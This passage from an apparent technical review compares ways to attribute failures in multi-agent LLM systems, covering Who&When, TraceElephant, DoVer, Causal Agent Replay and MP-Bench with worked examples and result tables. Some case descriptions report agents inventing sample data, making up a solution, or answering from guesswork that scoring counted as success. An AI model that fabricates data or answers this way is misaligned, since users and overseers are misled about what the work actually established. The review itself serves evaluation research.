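The role rule and the formula can also disagree. Suppose B has no duty to check A's work but could have spotted the error anyway. The run is still recoverable after step 1 under the formula, but under the role rule the label does not move to B, since B missed no duty.

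TraceElephant contains 220 failures out of 380 runs. Of these failures, 44 come from SWE-Agent, a single-agent coding system whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components, and 176 come from CaptainAgent and Magentic-One. TraceElephant also records more than Who&When does. For each step, the trace includes what the agent received as well as what it produced, so a reader can see its instructions, the earlier messages available to it and the results of its tools. When a run has two errors, this can show whether B copied A's mistake or made its own.

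Chen and colleagues judge that output-only logs contain too little information for reliable attribution in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When failures. On their own benchmark, they tested an agent that searches the trace for the error. Removing the inputs and the system description cut its step accuracy from 30 to 17 per cent and its agent accuracy from 66 to 54 per cent.

Each trace also comes with a system that researchers can rerun. Letting the same searching agent test up to three suspected steps by replay raised its step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. The replay covers only the three steps after a correction, because many failures came from system design and even a good correction might not rescue the whole run. A successful test is therefore evidence that the correction helped locally, but it can't establish that failure was inevitable at that step.

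Three experts labelled the runs. Their independent first-round labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Alpha can only be calculated from runs that more than one expert labelled, but the paper says the experts divided the runs evenly among themselves and doesn't say how many runs overlapped. The final labels are unanimous because the experts settled their remaining differences by discussion, so the first-round 0.64 is a better guide to how clearly the definition identifies a step.

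### Causal Agent Replay: resampling each step

Shah measures how often recovery happens instead of asking whether it was possible. Causal Agent Replay represents a run as a chain in which each action depends on everything the agent could see at that point. A developer can intervene by forcing a chosen action, replacing a tool's result, editing the message history, switching to another model from some step onwards, or resampling a step.

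To attribute a failure, the program resamples the chosen step and every later step. It also calculates a confidence interval for how much this changes the share of bad outcomes.

The effect of resampling a step is the drop in the probability of failure from 1. In the joint run, resampling step 1 gives both A and B a new turn, so the run fails with probability 0.3² = 0.09. Resampling step 3 leaves A's error in place, so the run fails if B errs again, which has probability 0.3. In the overdetermined run, the probability of failure is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 after resampling step 1, and 1 after resampling any later step.

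| Step resampled | Joint run: chance of failure | Joint run: effect | Overdetermined run: chance of failure | Overdetermined run: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 (C) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 (B) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (C) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

C did nothing wrong at step 2, but its step has the same effect as B's in the joint run because resampling it also gives B a new turn. To avoid blaming a step like C's, Shah's rule selects the point of commitment, which is the latest step whose confidence interval excludes zero. The rule selects B's step in the joint run and A's in the overdetermined run, as does TraceElephant's definition.

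The rule considers only whether the replays can detect an effect, not how large the effect is. Suppose A errs only 10 per cent of the time and B errs 90 per cent of the time. In the joint run, resampling B's step now has an effect of 0.1, and resampling A's has an effect of 0.91. With enough replays, the rule still selects B. With ten, there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten attempts at step 3 fail again, and the rule then moves to an earlier step. The label can therefore depend on the number of replays.

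### Shapley values for the two errors

Effects measured one step at a time also add up to more than the total effect when two errors cause a failure together. In the joint run with q = 0.3, resampling A's turn while keeping B's error lowers the chance of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. Resampling B's turn while keeping A's error also has an effect of 0.7. These add up to 1.4, but resampling both turns lowers the chance of failure only from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. The sum is even larger for the effects in the table above, where everything after the resampled step runs again (0.91 + 0.70 = 1.61 for A and B).

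Shah divides the total using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that gives each step its average marginal effect. Let v(S) be the chance of failure when the steps in S keep their recorded actions and the agents choose all the other steps again. For the joint run:

- v(neither) = 0.3² = 0.09
- v(A) = v(B) = 0.3
- v(A and B) = 1

Fixing A's recorded error first raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, a marginal effect of 0.21. Fixing it after B's raises the chance from 0.3 to 1, a marginal effect of 0.7. The average is (0.21 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.455. B's value is the same by symmetry, and C's two steps get zero. In general, each error gets

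½ [(q − q²) + (1 − q)] = ½ (1 − q²),

so the two values add up to 1 − q² = 0.91, exactly the total effect.

A long run has too many orders to try, so the program samples some at random and pairs each with its reverse. It runs fresh replays for every comparison. Reusing earlier estimates would take less compute but would make the marginal effects seem to have no sampling error.

Shah checked the estimator, using the same q, on a three-step model that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. It returned 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps, close to the exact 0.455, and about zero for the third. The reported sum is 0.909, so, allowing for rounding, the third step must have received between 0.01 and 0.03, presumably from sampling noise.

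This validation used a synthetic model in which Shah specified the causal structure, so the right answer was known in advance. It shows that the estimator calculates correctly. Real agents add a problem that the test model doesn't have. To estimate v(B), the program must insert B's recorded message into a run in which A has chosen again, and that message may respond to an instruction that A didn't give in the new run.

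The Shapley values also don't show which kind of run this is. In the overdetermined version, v(neither) is 0.51 and the other three values are 1, so A and B get 0.245 each. The split is equal in both runs. Only the total differs, and that difference shrinks when errors are rare. With q = 0.05, each error gets 0.499 in the joint run and 0.451 in the overdetermined one. A pairwise interaction index, which compares a joint effect with the separate ones, would distinguish the two runs.

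### DCFA: the largest reduction in failure

*DCFA* defines a step as the decisive error if correcting it alone recovers the right answer. If several errors contribute and no single correction fully recovers the right answer, *DCFA* selects the step whose correction "yields the largest reduction in the system failure".

In the overdetermined run, correcting either A or B while leaving the other error in place doesn't turn failure into success, so both reductions are zero and the fallback produces a tie. The joint run is also a tie, because correcting either error fully rescues it. The paper's introduction breaks the tie in the joint run by describing the decisive error as the earliest action whose correction turns failure into success, although the formal definition doesn't specify order.

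Measuring how wrong the answer is can break a tie between steps, but the choice isn't always sensible. In the overdetermined ticket run, the team's total was 12 euros off. Correcting only the planner leaves it 54 euros off, and correcting only the solver leaves it 48 euros off. Either correction makes the total worse because the two mistakes partly cancelled out. The fallback would have to choose the solver because correcting it increases the error less.

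The search method in *DCFA* doesn't test corrections separately anyway. A language model writes a corrected version of the trace. To score step i, the method combines corrected steps 1 to i with the original later steps, has a model simulate the outcome, and measures how close its meaning is to the right answer. The score for step i is the improvement over correcting only steps 1 to i − 1:

ΔS(i) = S(steps 1 to i corrected) − S(steps 1 to i − 1 corrected).

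The order of correction therefore determines the result. In the joint run, correcting step 1 is enough for success, so A gets all the credit. In the overdetermined run, success also requires correcting step 3, so B gets all the credit.

A worked example in the paper has the same difficulty. A Magentic-One team had to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, and answered "k" instead of a backtick. At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on without checking them, and at step 12 the assistant made up a solution. *DCFA* selects step 12 because it has the largest corrective effect. But the formula scores step 12 after steps 8 and 9 have been corrected. If the run needed all three corrections to succeed, step 12 would get the credit because it was corrected last.

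| Definition | Joint run | Overdetermined run |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, later actions unchanged | A | no step |
| Who&When, later actions made correct | A | A |
| Who&When, later agents run again | A | A in 70% of replays, otherwise no step |
| ReplayRCA, highest causal repair | B | A |
| TraceElephant, earliest inevitable step | B | A |
| Causal Agent Replay, point of commitment | B | A |
| Causal Agent Replay, Shapley values | 0.455 each | 0.245 each |
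| DCFA, formal definition | tie | tie |
| DCFA, search score | A | B |

### Ten small slips

Suppose ten agents act in turn, each makes one small slip, and the run fails if it contains six or more slips. With the rest held fixed, correcting any one slip leaves nine, so no single correction prevents the failure. Preventing it takes five corrections, and any five are enough, so there are 252 different minimal repairs.

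The slips differ only in position, yet most of the definitions still select one. If all actions after the correction become correct, correcting any of the first six slips rescues the run, and Who&When's rule selects the first. TraceElephant selects the sixth, because failure is inevitable once six slips have occurred. If the simulated outcome is simply right or wrong, DCFA's search score gives all the credit to the fifth, because correcting the first five leaves an acceptable number. Shapley values divide the effect equally among the ten slips, which is a fair description of the run but gives a developer no particular place to start.

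If the nine later agents run again and each slips with probability 0.3, the run succeeds 97 per cent of the time when the first slip is corrected and 90 per cent of the time when it isn't. The correction itself adds only 7 percentage points, so the 97 per cent figure alone makes the evidence against the first agent look stronger than it is. The rest of the improvement comes from giving nine agents another try, and the placebo in Canale and Soulis' benchmark would remove that part.

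In principle, the point of commitment is the sixth slip. Resampling that step rescues the run only if the last five agents all avoid slipping, which happens 17 per cent of the time at q = 0.3. But if the agents slip 90 per cent of the time, even redoing all ten steps succeeds in only about one run in 600. With an ordinary number of replays, the method would find no effect at any step and so would select none. This may be the more realistic case, because agents that all slip in one run probably slip often.

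### What another definition could fix

Some of these disagreements are only about conventions. A benchmark could specify that the later agents run again, how many times, and what share of the replays must succeed. It could also specify whether the target is the first error whose correction would have worked or the last chance to avoid failure. Both are reasonable targets, but they are different steps in the joint run. A fallback like DCFA's, with a stated tie-break, would select a step where Who&When selects none.

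Testing on runs with one injected error won't help to choose between these conventions, because the definitions agree when there is only one error. Who&When Pro is a benchmark of such runs. According to *ReCast*, it was built by injecting a controlled error into each successful run and keeping the runs that then failed.

No convention for choosing one agent and one step can also record how two errors combined. When only A errs, every definition above selects A, and when only B errs, every definition selects B. A single label for the overdetermined run therefore has to match the label for one of those runs. If the label is A, the developer can't tell whether correcting A will be enough or whether B needs correcting too. In the joint run, correcting either error is enough, so the developer can follow either label. The format loses information about both runs, but it is more misleading about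 the overdetermined one.

A single label also leaves no way to record that the evidence is inconclusive. *Before the Fall* compares the chance of failure from points within a run with the chance from the start. Of 25 natural failures, replay located a point where the run went wrong in 13. Another 5 were failing from the start, and 7 gave unstable results. The paper argues for reporting that uncertainty instead of assigning a root cause to every failure. Allowing an extra answer such as "no stable step" would be enough to record the uncertainty, but it wouldn't describe two errors.

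*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that returns sets of repairs instead. Correcting everything in a set makes the replay succeed, and correcting only part of it does not. For the joint run, the method returns {A} and {B} as separate sets, because either correction works. For the overdetermined run, it returns {A, B}, because both corrections are necessary. In 90 synthetic cases, the method found every correct collection of repairs, using 25 replays on average, compared with 56 for trying all single steps and pairs. Picking the two steps with the highest Shapley values succeeded when both needed correcting, but it also returned a pair when either correction would have been enough.

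The method matched exhaustive search in a further 24 cases with a small language model. But in all of these tests it had the correct messages to substitute, which a developer investigating a new failure wouldn't have. It also tests a pair of steps only if neither depends on the other, so it would not test A and B together if B used A's message. It returned an answer for none of the 30 test cases of that kind.

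The definition itself covers such pairs, and a four-step run is short enough to test every single step and every pair. That takes 11 comparisons, including the unmodified run as a control. The ten-slip run is harder because Li and colleagues stop at pairs, so their method would find no repair. Testing every set of up to five slips takes 638 comparisons, each repeated to allow for chance, and would yield 252 equally good repairs.

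## DoVer: failures that can be repaired in more than one place

When a multi-agent system gets stuck, it often makes a new plan and starts again, so one failed run can contain several failed attempts at the same task. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-read 29 failed runs from Who&When on GAIA questions and judged 14 of the labels uncertain. They found three reasons for the uncertainty, and half of the 14 cases had two of them.

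In nine cases, the run contained several attempts, each of which could have its own decisive error. In five, it was unclear whether to blame the orchestrator or the agent that received its instructions. In three of those, the orchestrator told an agent to open a PDF that another agent had apparently never downloaded. In seven cases, Ma and colleagues found no clear error at the labelled step.

When a run contains several failed attempts, they jointly cause its failure, because success in any one would have been enough. The Who&When formula selects the earliest decisive error, which is usually in the first attempt, but the experts' labels don't always follow this rule. In Case 47, an agent ignored an instruction to unzip a file at step 24. The system then made a new plan, wrote faulty code and returned a wrong answer. The experts labeled step 51, in the second attempt, but the formula would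 select step 24 if unzipping the file would have led to the right answer.

Models matched the uncertain labels less often. GPT-4o named the labelled step in 44 per cent of the 15 certain cases and 24 per cent of the 14 uncertain ones. For GPT-5, the figures were 53 and 7 per cent. A sentence in the paper's appendix reports the opposite pattern. The uncertainty of the labels may not explain the whole gap. In five of the certain cases, the labelled step is where a content filter blocked a request to the language model, and that kind of error message is easy to find in a log.

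The prompt also affected accuracy. In about 14 per cent of the hand-crafted runs, GPT-4o named a step beyond the end of the log. When Ma and colleagues numbered the steps and added a reminder of the experts' guideline, its step accuracy on those runs rose from 6 to 24 per cent. Prompt formatting therefore caused some of the very low accuracy reported in 2025.

### Case 3: four attempts in one run

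In Case 3, a Magentic-One team had to find an entry from 1–7 August 2015 on NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day website. The entry leads to the city of Marquette, then to the Marquette Building in Chicago, and then to its architects, Holabird & Roche. The team got stuck looking for the entry.

| Attempt | Steps | Approach | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–38 | Scroll through the archive | At step 32, the web agent did not scroll straight to the bottom as instructed |
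| 2 | 39–65 | Use the site's calendar | At steps 53–55, the orchestrator ordered a click on a year control that did not exist, and the web agent clicked something unrelated |
| 3 | 66–87 | Scroll again | Much the same as the first attempt, though it ended with the idea of using patterns in the web addresses |
| 4 | 88–92 | Use patterns in the web addresses | A content filter blocked a request and the run ended |

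Who&When attributes the failure to the web agent at step 32. That is defensible under the earliest-error rule, but it leaves out the orchestrator. In the second attempt, the orchestrator could have checked which controls the page had, or the web agent could have reported that the year control was missing. Either might have been enough. Moving the label to the second attempt wouldn't fix this, because the label would still identify only one of the two agents.

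The label also leaves out the fourth attempt, which might have worked if the filter had not stopped it. TraceElephant's definition, the earliest step after which failure is inevitable, would probably select a step in that attempt. A developer who sees only "web agent, step 32" will work on scrolling and won't find out about the invalid instruction or the filter.

### How DoVer tests a diagnosis

Ma and colleagues propose testing a diagnosis by acting on it instead of comparing it with a label. DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", needs a system that saves its state at every step. It then works as follows:

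1. **Split.** A language model finds the steps where the system makes or replaces a plan, and cuts the log into attempts at those points.
2. **Hypothesise.** For each failed attempt, a model names an agent, a step and a reason.
3. **Edit.** A model writes a small change to the orchestrator's plan, or to its instruction to another agent.
4. **Re-run.** The system returns to the chosen step, applies the edit and continues from there. It does this three times for each edit.

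The second stage still produces one label, but for each attempt instead of the whole run. If several agents are responsible, the prompt requires the model to choose the most relevant one. For Case 3, DoVer could therefore report up to four errors, but it would have to choose between the orchestrator and the web agent in the second attempt. It also tests each edit separately.

A hypothesis is validated if at least two of the three re-runs succeed. Otherwise, a model checks whether the agents carried out the edit and how many milestones they reached, out of up to five taken from a human solution. If the agents carried out the edit in at least two re-runs, the hypothesis is partially validated when those re-runs also gained about one milestone, and refuted when they did not. All other hypotheses are inconclusive.

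In Case 3, the model attributed the first attempt's failure to the web agent's aimless scrolling. The edit told the agent to search the archive directly, restrict the search to the right week and look for "city lights" or "horizon". The system then found the answer, which validated the hypothesis. This doesn't test the experts' label at step 32, because the published logs had no saved states and Ma and colleagues had to rerun the tasks and work on the new failures.

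### Results

| Tasks | Failed tasks edited | Attempts edited | Re-runs that succeeded (%) | Validated (%) | Refuted (%) | Inconclusive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 23 | 72 | 17.6 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 66.7 |
| GAIA, from Who&When | 25 | 99 | 17.6 | 16.2 | 21.2 | 57.6 |
| GAIA, other Level 1 tasks | 25 | 63 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| GSMPlus | 141 | 198 | 49.0 | – | – | – |

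The first three rows are for Magentic-One. GSMPlus is a set of maths problems, which Ma and colleagues gave to a different team of agents called MathChat. In their summary, DoVer turned 18 to 28 per cent of failed trials into successes on GAIA and AssistantBench, and 49 per cent on GSMPlus. It validated or refuted between 30 and 60 per cent of the hypotheses.

The success rates are shares of re-runs, not of tasks. A typical GAIA or AssistantBench task had about three edits with three re-runs each, and the DoVer paper doesn't report how many tasks were rescued at least once. *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) reports results by task for DoVer with four newer models. The pass rates imply that DoVer rescued 9 to 25 per cent of failed GAIA tasks and 10 to 18 per cent of failed AssistantBench tasks. A simpler loop, in which a model inspects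 the run, reasons about what to change and tries it, did about as well.

Intervening in the middle of a run seems to matter. Ma and colleagues also tried two methods that criticise the final answer and then revise it or continue the run. Neither rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA tasks from Who&When.

DoVer's main argument against the single label is that different edits can each repair the same failure, but it doesn't count the tasks where this happened. The 49 validated hypotheses in the first three rows come from 73 tasks, so each could belong to a different task.

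Stronger evidence comes from single agents. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) took 60 failed runs of a small Qwen model in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and tried several replacement actions at three points in each run, comparing each replacement with the agent's original action. At 150 of the 180 points, the best replacement raised the chance of success by at least 20 percentage points, so at least 45 of the 60 runs must have had two or more such points. ALFWorld has no irreversible actions, so late repairs are probably easier there than in, say, a system that issues refunds.

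### When a repair works

Ma and colleagues never re-ran the original step without an edit, so their results don't separate the effect of the edit from the effect of trying again. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, made that comparison. When MathChat failed on GSMPlus, re-running it succeeded 42.1 per cent of the time without changes and 49.4 per cent of the time with a correction, a difference of 7.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval −3.0 to 17.7).

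That study's models and edits differ from DoVer's, so subtracting 42.1 from DoVer's 49 per cent would be wrong. Still, most of DoVer's successes on GSMPlus could come from re-running the task rather than from the edits. That is less likely on GAIA, where Magentic-One in the same study succeeded in only 2.7 per cent of unchanged re-runs and 7.6 per cent of re-runs with a correction.

Even if two of three re-runs must succeed, a useless edit can still pass by chance. If each re-run succeeds with probability p regardless of the edit, a useless edit passes with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 38 per cent for p = 0.421 and 0.2 per cent for p = 0.027.

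An edit that clearly helps may still not have removed the original cause. Huang and colleagues corrected local errors that a model had judged not to be decisive on their own. For MathChat on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, this raised the rescue rate from 1 to 42 per cent. The model may have misjudged those errors, but a stronger model wrote the corrections, and a good enough correction at a harmless step can also let the agents succeed despite a mistake made elsewhere. DoVer has a similar weakness because the model that writes its edits sees the correct answer, although its prompt forbids revealing it.

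A run can be scored as successful without having solved the task properly. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages it had extracted didn't contain the weather records. On a complete re-run, the team still had no records, but it gave the correct answer, 30 per cent, while stating that it had relied on general historical patterns. The score counts this run as a repair.

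*CausalFlow* reports that on tasks with short, fixed answers, broad rewrites can recover many failures, sometimes more than targeted repairs do. A high repair rate on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method can find the faulty step.

DoVer edits only what the orchestrator writes. Ma and colleagues chose this so that the method would work without changes to the other agents' code, but it can leave the source of a failure unclear. In Case 3, the diagnosis was that the web agent had scrolled aimlessly despite explicit guidance, and the edit that worked changed the guidance. The web agent may have been at fault, or the guidance may have been too vague. Finding out would require keeping the guidance and correcting only the web agent's action. DoVer also needs an orchestrator to edit, and Lu and Zhang could apply it to only one of the four team designs they tested.

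### When a repair fails

Some failed repairs are informative. In Case 46, the web agent had already opened a data file, but the hypothesis was that it had been unable to find it. The edit was an instruction to open the file. The agent followed it, and the run failed again. It was reasonable to count the hypothesis as refuted, but the result doesn't show that the web agent made no other mistake at that step.

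The agents often can't carry out the edit. In Case 21, the web agent had to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for doing so and scrolled down one page. Ma and colleagues then added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDFs. After that, Case 21 and two other inconclusive cases could be solved by editing only the orchestrator's messages. Before these changes, a failed repair was better evidence of the web agent's limited tools than of a wrong diagnosis.

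Agents may also follow an edit only briefly. According to *AgentTether* (2026), agents in a simulated bank acted on a correct diagnosis at first, then drifted back to their earlier behaviour or repeated useless tool calls. Such a run could pass DoVer's check that the agents carried out the edit, and the correct diagnosis would then count as refuted.

The most serious case is overdetermination. In the overdetermined ticket run, every re-run with one edit fails because the other error remains. Unless a correct discount or fare counts as a milestone, DoVer would refute both hypotheses, even though the run has no other errors. Li and colleagues saw the same problem in their tests, where replaying single edits found none of the repairs that needed two changes.

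It is hard to say how common such failures are. In the bank simulation, 76 per cent of 78 failures broke more than one required check, but many of the later violations may have followed from the first. Canale and Soulis had 13 models each propose one correction for each of 62 failures. For 5 of the failures, none of the corrections worked, and Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

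### Repair as a replacement for attribution accuracy

A repair test with an unedited control is a better way to judge a debugging tool than accuracy against a single label. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy or correcting the amount would repair the run. Scoring against a single label would count one of these steps as a wrong answer, even though a repair test would accept either.

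The two measures can also rank models differently. Canale and Soulis used the step most often chosen by the other models as a label. GPT-6 Astra matched this label most often, in 87 per cent of cases, but ranked eighth for repair. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.43. However, the repair ranking is noisy, with a split-half reliability of 0.47, so the correlation is a poor guide to how far the measures differ.

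However, repair scores are narrower in scope than attribution because they only measure whether a particular change helped a particular system finish its task. In the refund example, both repairs score well, but only one is at the point where the agent first went wrong. Canale and Soulis accept that a study of why agents fail also needs labels. Qi and colleagues recommend combining attribution, verification and repair, and replacing the single responsible point with a set of responsible points.

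A repair-based answer also depends on which model runs the rest of the task, whereas the fact that the planner misread a discount rule does not. Liao and Liang used re-runs to find the best place to repair each failure in a smaller set of ALFWorld failures that some repair had helped. When a larger Qwen model did the re-runs, the best place matched the original agent's in 32 per cent of runs, whereas two halves of the original agent's own re-runs agreed in 62 per cent. After one round of training on repairs, the agent no longer needed help at 73 to 82 per cent of the points where it had needed it before. Ma and colleagues avoided this mismatch by using GPT-4o for both the original runs and the re-runs, but their validated repairs may not hold for a newer model.

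Finally, DoVer edits a message in one recorded run, which doesn't fix the system, and the same instruction might harm other runs. *DAAF* (2026) instead edits lasting parts of the system and checks whether runs that used to succeed still do. Its edits repaired 62.7 per cent of the original failures and broke 3.2 per cent of the runs that had worked. Re-running the unchanged system succeeded on 12.1 per cent of the original failures. When a language model read the trace and chose the edit directly, it repaired 35.7 per cent of the failures and broke 19.4 per cent of the working runs.

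## MP-Bench: experts who choose different steps

Ma and colleagues found uncertain labels in Who&When by re-reading runs that experts had already discussed and settled. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark that preserves disagreement between experts. Three experts independently marked every step of 289 runs and did not have to agree.

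The runs come from the same kinds of system as those in Who&When. Magentic-One produced 169 of them, averaging 33 steps, and teams assembled by CaptainAgent produced the other 120, averaging 8. The three experts were freelancers with at least five years of work in AI who had passed an interview and a trial on sample runs. Each spent about 31 minutes on a Magentic-One run and 14 on a CaptainAgent run, for a combined total of 346 hours.

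Each expert recorded whether the action at each step was wrong. If it was, the expert also explained why and described what the agent should have done instead, which the benchmark calls the ideal action. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged as wrong, all three flagged 16.2 per cent, two flagged 27.8 per cent, and only one flagged 56.1 per cent.

These shares make the experts look further apart than they were. They imply that when one expert flagged a step, each of the others also flagged it 48 per cent of the time on average. They also leave out the steps that nobody flagged, on which all three agreed. Even so, agreement was modest. On the kappa scale, the shares imply a value of at most 0.48, however many steps went unflagged, and about 0.36 if the experts flagged a third of all steps. (The experts who labelled TraceElephant, asked for one decisive step per run, had a first-round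 alpha of 0.64 in the figures from Chen and colleagues, but that was a different task.)

### Web-first or code-first

In the paper's main example, a team of agents had to answer a question about the 1928 Olympics. At step 2, the orchestrator called a data analyst. At step 3, the analyst wrote code that used made-up sample data, and at step 4 the orchestrator ran it. A single label marks step 3 as the decisive error.

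An expert who thinks the team should have looked up the figures on the web first would object to step 2, because the orchestrator called the wrong agent. An expert who accepts starting with code would object to step 3, because the analyst invented the data. A third expert might object to step 4, because the orchestrator could have read the code before running it. In and colleagues argue that all three objections are reasonable, and that the choice depends on what the expert considers a correct way to do the task.

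In the example, the run would probably have succeeded if the orchestrator had called a web agent or if the analyst had asked for real data, so steps 2 and 3 could both be decisive errors. Two experts could agree on that and still give different answers if each had to name only one step.

Under MP-Bench's written guide, the experts flagged every incorrect action, including every repeat of the same mistake. An expert who prefers the web-first plan should therefore flag both step 2 and step 3, unless inventing data is acceptable once the analyst has been called. The example is thus a better illustration of disagreement over a single label than of how MP-Bench was made.

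The guide also has experts judge whether an action was correct, not whether it caused the failure. An expert should therefore flag the planner's misreading in the preempted ticket run, which was plainly incorrect but had no effect on the answer. The paper's formal definition is of "failure-inducing" steps, and the labels fit it only if incorrect actions and causes of failure are the same thing.

### Ranked lists and nDCG

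MP-Bench combines the three experts' marks into one list for each run, with the steps flagged by the most experts first. A language model merges the experts' reasons and ideal actions for each step into a single explanation.

To produce a comparable list, a model reads the whole log three times, each time naming every step where it finds an error. Steps that appear in more of the three answers rank higher. The list is scored with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure also used to evaluate search engines. The score is higher when the list contains the right steps and places the most important ones near the top.

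Suppose that in the four-step run with two errors, all three experts flag A's error at step 1, two flag B's error at step 3, and one flags C at step 4 for returning the answer unchecked. With linear gain, a step is worth the number of experts who flagged it. The score divides the value of the step in position i of a model's list by log₂(i + 1), so later positions count for less. Suppose a model lists steps 3, 1 and 2.

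| Position | Weight | Experts' list | Value × weight | Model's list | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | Step 1 (3 experts) | 3.00 | Step 3 (2 experts) | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.63 | Step 3 (2 experts) | 1.26 | Step 1 (3 experts) | 1.89 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Step 4 (1 expert) | 0.50 | Step 2 (none) | 0.00 |
| Total | | | 4.76 | | 3.89 |

The model's nDCG is 3.89 / 4.76 = 0.82. With exponential gain, a step that n experts flagged is worth 2ⁿ − 1, so the three steps are worth 7, 3 and 1. The score is then 0.79. This version gives more weight to the steps that every expert flagged. The benchmark mostly uses nDCG@5, which ignores everything after the fifth position.

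The model put the steps in the wrong order, missed one and included a harmless one, but still scored 0.82. Adding step 4 to the end of its list would raise its score to 0.91, even though it would then have blamed every step in the run. Extra steps at the end of a list can never lower an nDCG score. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found a similar problem on Aegis, where the right answer is a set of agents. Blaming every agent scored 49.2 per cent on micro-F1, which gives partial credit, while GPT-4.1 scored 50.0 per cent. When an answer had to match the whole set exactly, blaming every agent was right 1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 20.7 per cent for GPT-4.1.

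### Results

| nDCG@5 | Hand-crafted, exponential | Hand-crafted, linear | Automatic, exponential | Automatic, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

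Every model easily beat a random ranking on the hand-crafted runs, including Qwen3-8B, which is small enough to run on one graphics card. On the automatic runs, the exception was o3-mini, which was only slightly better than random with exponential gain and slightly worse with linear gain, although In and colleagues describe all the models as substantially better than random.

Random ranking is also a weak baseline. In the worked example, listing steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the order they happened would score 0.93 without reading any of them, more than the model's 0.82. This is partly because the run is so short, but the average automatic run has only eight steps. The MP-Bench paper doesn't report the position-only baseline that Naagarajan and Streif recommend, so readers can't tell how much of a score like 0.79 came from reading the log.

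Having each model read the log ten times instead of three raised every model's score on the hand-crafted runs, by 0.03 to 0.06. On the automatic runs, it raised five of the six scores and slightly lowered GPT-5.1's. Small changes are weak evidence, though, because the paper reports the scores for three readings twice, and the two figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the automatic runs differ by 0.023.

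Extra samples may help by ranking steps more finely rather than by adding perspectives. With three samples, a step can appear in one, two or all three answers, so many steps are tied. Ten samples give a much finer ranking even if they add no new perspectives.

The temperature results suggest that variety among the readings matters less than the paper claims. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. At zero the three readings should be nearly identical, so scores should fall sharply if they depend on sampling several perspectives. For four of the five models tested, the score at zero was within 0.02 of the model's best score at any temperature. Only Qwen3-8B fell much further, from 0.48 to 0.39. For the larger models, one reading that lists every error apparently accounts for most of the score.

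The evidence for mixing models is stronger. Mixtures of three models, with one reading from each, scored 0.48 to 0.50 on the hand-crafted runs, compared with 0.44 for the best single model with three readings. On the automatic runs, the mixtures scored 0.79 to 0.82, and the best single model scored 0.79. Answers also varied more between different models than between repeated samples of one model.

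The advice to mix model *families* has less evidence behind it. A mixture of three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and GPT-oss-120B, scored 0.48 and 0.80. Replacing one of them with Claude raised the score by 0.01 to 0.02 on the hand-crafted runs. On the automatic runs, it raised the score in two cases and lowered it slightly in the third.

In the benchmark, GPT-5.1 also grades each model's explanations from 1 to 10 against the experts' merged ones. Every model except Qwen3-8B scored between 7.4 and 8.3, and using other models as graders barely changed the models' ranking. But o3-mini scored 7.4 on the automatic runs, where its ranking of steps was close to random. A good grade seems to mean that an explanation reads plausibly for a given step, which is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model can find the step.

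### Were the models weak or the labels wrong?

In and colleagues conclude that language models did badly on earlier benchmarks because of how those benchmarks were designed, not because the models were incapable. On Who&When, Zhang and colleagues had reported a best step accuracy of 14.2 per cent, and some of their methods did worse than guessing.

This argument is partly right, because if experts would defend several different steps, a benchmark that accepts only one will mark some sensible answers wrong. But the MP-Bench experiments changed the models, the runs, the question and the scoring all at once. Models are prompted to find the one mistake responsible for the failure in Who&When, but every mistake in MP-Bench. Finding every mistake is in some ways easier, because the model doesn't have to work out which of them mattered. A list with the decisive error in third place gets partial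 credit on MP-Bench, but a model that can't tell which item on its list is decisive still has a weakness.

The scores aren't on the same scale, either. If the Who&When label for the four-step run is step 1, a model that answers "step 3" has an accuracy of zero. The same answer gets 2 / 4.76, or 0.42, when scored against the experts' ranked list. So we can't read 0.44 on MP-Bench as three times better than 14 per cent on Who&When.

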